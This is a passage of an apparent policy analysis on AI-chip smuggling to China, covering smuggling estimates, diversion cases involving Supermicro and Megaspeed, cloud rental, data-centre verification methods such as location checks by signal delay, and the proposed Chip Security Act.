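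The other method starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplies the number of dealers by the sales per dealer, then scales up the total to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. This gives a median of 700,000.

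The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

These totals cover almost all of the first method's 90% range, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI says it can't confidently choose between rates of 10% and 80% based on the evidence. Its report gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

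Another weakness is that two cases, those of Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the alleged total. The two methods are also not fully independent, because both draw on press reports and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging their results produces a narrower range than either method gives alone, which would be fully justified only if their errors were unrelated.

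Other researchers' similar figures are weak support for Epoch AI's estimate because the methods overlap. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled much of its second method on the think tank's work, and ChinaTalk's estimate started from the think tank's figure.

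Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 29 times a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 102 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June and October 2026 would hold about 800 chips if each had eight, or 0.3% of the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone.

### Diversion after a lawful delivery

The largest known case began with sales that looked lawful. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, including one of its executives, with conspiring to send AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the company sold $2.5 billion of servers to a buyer they call Company-1. They say Company-1 could not store or use so many machines, and that brokers took most of them to China. The indictment explicitly traces only about $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all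 of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

If these allegations are right, an inspector who opened a crate on its way to Company-1 would have found genuine servers, with accurate papers, going to the company that had bought them. Inspectors could have stopped the servers on their later, unlawful journey only if it passed an inspection point and they recognised the cargo.

Checks at the buyer's premises may have failed too. The defendants allegedly used dummy servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

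In October, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of the three men, Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges and is awaiting trial. Ruei-Tsang Chang is still at large. Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how many servers reached China or what the other defendants did.

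On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, in an indictment announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao, a Chinese citizen they describe as a fugitive, used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China.

According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in the machines at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Some of those could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*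 (2026). A published census could settle much of the question, though outsiders would want to check it because Megaspeed is paying for it.

Officials who checked Megaspeed's chips in June 2025 also interviewed Alice Huang, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). When BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out. In the December indictment, however, prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of them with ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed itself is not a defendant.

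The new allegation also affects Epoch AI's estimate, which treated Megaspeed and Supermicro's Company-1 as separate cases. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, the alleged total of 282,000 counts them twice.

An airport inspector who had recorded all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips would have seen no sign that anything was wrong, and neither would someone who knew only Nvidia's count of 86,000. The gap appears only when someone compares the two counts. Records made in transit are therefore useful even when they show nothing suspicious, because later inspectors can use them to know how many chips to expect.

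### Computing power without a shipment

A company in China can also rent servers in another country and use them over the internet. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimate because they were generally legal, with restrictions on the customer and the use. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for chips going to some of the data centres that serve Chinese companies. Customs officers could check that a shipment has this licence, but they can't know who will use the servers a year later.

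The company that runs the data centre can. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it report how much computing each customer has used, with auditors checking its logs and bills. The calculation is:

operations used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If each server held eight H100s, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, a month's use at 40% of peak speed would come to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium. A customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information to catch this.

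According to the Journal, the company had sent four engineers from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model. Customs officers looking for AI chips would have no reason to stop the engineers. Text takes up even less space. The 15 trillion words and word fragments in a large training set would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on three large hard drives. A 10-gigabit internet connection could carry the same data in about 13 hours without anyone having to travel.

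Some of China's computing power comes from its own factories. Foreign customs services have no record of chips that are made in China and delivered to Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through lawful imports and domestic production combined. Nvidia's H20 chips, which foreign customs services do have records of, accounted for about 220,000 of these.

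Inspections in transit also miss chips already in use, which seem to last. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, China would lose about 5,400 of its 1.2 million H100-equivalents annually. Older chips may fail more often, and all chips become less competitive as newer ones appear. But even a complete halt to imports would mainly slow the growth of China's computing power, and almost all of its existing chips would keep running for years.

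How much this undermines inspection depends on what the authority is trying to prevent. A company that wants to train the largest models needs many new chips, so limits on imports can hold it back. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power. A determined group could find enough in its own country or through smuggling.

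### Checking chips at the data centre

To find out where chips ended up, inspectors have to check them after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald assess six ways to do this that they think the United States could put in place within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Mostly | Low |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Yes | High |
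| Watching through installed cameras | Medium | Mostly | Medium, mainly during installation |
| Directing a live video tour | Medium | Mostly | Medium |
| Requesting the return of random chips | High | No | Medium |
| Measuring signal delay | High | No | Low |

"Mostly" in the table means that officials already use something similar that would need some modification. "High" means that smuggling brokers, companies using fronts and well-funded groups linked to a state would all find the method difficult to evade. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and nobody has tested the methods against each other. Their findings on individual methods suggest that some of those rated "High" don't meet that definition.

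To check documents, auditors would choose a random sample of chips and follow their invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records from the manufacturer to the data centre. This is cheap, and software could do much of the reading, but it fails when the people who write the documents are part of the smuggling scheme. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents for exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

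Inspectors at a data centre compare the chips' serial numbers with records of what should be there. American records are poorly suited to this because BIS knows what exporters have shipped, but most buyers don't have to tell it what they currently hold. Only data centres in a special approval programme must keep inventories and report twice a year. Even without a list, a visit can show that a building is far too small for the chips its owner bought. Prosecutors describe Company-1 in similar terms.

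The Supermicro case is a reason to doubt the high rating for visits. If the allegations are true, inspectors visited and were satisfied with what they saw. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check that the machines work. The most reliable check they suggest is to verify the identity of a sample of running chips using the chips' built-in keys.

Inspecting data centres by video saves travel, but AI can now generate convincing live footage of a compliant one. Inspectors can make faking harder by controlling the connection and giving the staff unexpected instructions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has long used sealed cameras. But in the years before 1991, when it relied heavily on routine inspections of sites that countries had declared, it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly,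 a visit or a camera can show that chips are missing from a data centre, but not where they went.

**Random returns.** BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in China would probably not make it in time. If 37% of a company's chips were gone, as Megaspeed's numbers might suggest, a request for ten would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time. If only 1% were gone, inspectors would need to request about 230 to have a 90% chance of including one. Inspectors can also keep making requests after a smuggled shipment has passed through an airport, because the chips will still be missing.

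The method needs a register that doesn't exist yet, and staff abroad who can tell a genuine chip from a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Signal delay can limit how far away a chip could be. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent can't have come from more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor could answer a computer in Singapore that quickly. One in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

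A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, provided that nobody has interfered with the measurement or copied the key. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that skilled operators could manipulate the network or take over one of the computers that send the messages. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the computers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Opening every server that enters the United States would cost about $175 million a year by the earlier estimate, but it would also give officers information that they can't get from a timing signal.

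A rough version already works on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology, starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it as a continuous first check, with periodic video inspections and visits where something looks wrong.

BIS could not do all this by itself. Avellar and Grunewald say it has a small budget and outdated technology, and they could not establish how systematically it does the document reviews it already has the power to do. Even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

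The companies and private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald want to involve would add staff, but they may also have an interest in the result. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips. Auditors would also need to look at who owns the customer, because even a perfect count of its chips would not reveal that. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

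### The gap between the factory and the data centre

A chip can't respond to a timing signal while it is switched off in a crate, so location checks based on signal delay can begin only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald say these checks could not detect a diversion in transit. Visits and video tours have the same limitation, because there is nothing to see at the data centre until the servers arrive.

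This part of the journey can last weeks if servers wait in a warehouse until a building is ready for them. If smugglers take a server from the warehouse, the first sign may be that it never responds from its declared address. By then it could be running in China.

Transit inspections and checks on where chips are installed would work better together. An officer or an assembler could record each chip's serial number as it leaves the country where the server was built. The owner would then have a set time, perhaps 60 days, to connect the chip at its declared site. If the chip was not connected in time, BIS would ask the owner where it was, and customs services along the route could search for it among recent shipments. Construction delays at honest companies would cause many false alarms, so owners would need a way to show inspectors servers that were still in their crates.

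Location checks also do little about chips smuggled before the checks began. A manufacturer can offer the necessary software as an update, but someone who already holds smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

### Location checks in Congress

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included it and two other export control bills (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill but was expected to within days. It has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell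 Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

The committee's version of the act gives the Commerce Department a year to bring in the requirement and a choice of methods, including inspections, location signals and written statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location signals would add the most. Written statements would add little, because people accused of smuggling in earlier cases had allegedly given their suppliers false ones.

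*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the act calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to prepare, and that its deadlines are too long. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound. The department could address this by making some visits unannounced.

Chip makers have opposed the requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

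Location checks seem feasible, since a prototype works on the H100 and Nvidia is building its own version. But nobody has yet tested a compulsory system against owners who want to defeat it.

Nvidia also objects on security grounds. It argued publicly in August 2025 that building back doors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a way in. A location check doesn't have to let anyone switch off a chip, but it does add software that attackers could study. Foreign customers may also distrust it. Days before Nvidia's statement, Chinese officials had summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20. If location checks drove lawful buyers in other countries to a competitor's chips, the United States would lose some of its influence over where computing power goes.

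The bills would also change what airport inspectors look for. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and some other countries for at least 18 months. During the ban, an officer who found such a chip on its way to China would not need to check whether BIS had licensed it.

### What leaky inspections can still achieve

Supporters of transit inspection can accept these gaps and still argue that it is worth doing, because smugglers have to pay for front companies, middlemen and lost shipments, and they pass the costs on to buyers. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, $100 million buys only as many chips as $50–67 million would at the manufacturer's price. But the whole system of controls causes this premium, and nobody has worked out how much of it is due to inspections.

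A find can also expose a smuggling network and show investigators where to look next. If the original buyer of a seized server has told a supplier that the machine is still in its data centre, investigators have a good reason to visit that site. Such leads help with the weakest part of data centre inspections, choosing which of thousands of sites to visit.

Inspections may also push Chinese companies from smuggling chips towards renting computing power abroad. The machines would then stay in countries where officials can inspect them, and the provider could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Neither is possible with servers smuggled into China. American officials who mainly want to limit Chinese AI development may see little benefit, since the companies would still get computing power, but the change could be a real improvement for officials worried about military use if the data centres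 keep honest records of their customers.

These benefits grow as inspectors catch more shipments, and none requires catching nearly all of them. The same benefits would help less under an international agreement with a low threshold. Higher prices won't stop a government that can afford them, and chips from earlier shipments might already be running when inspectors make their first seizure.
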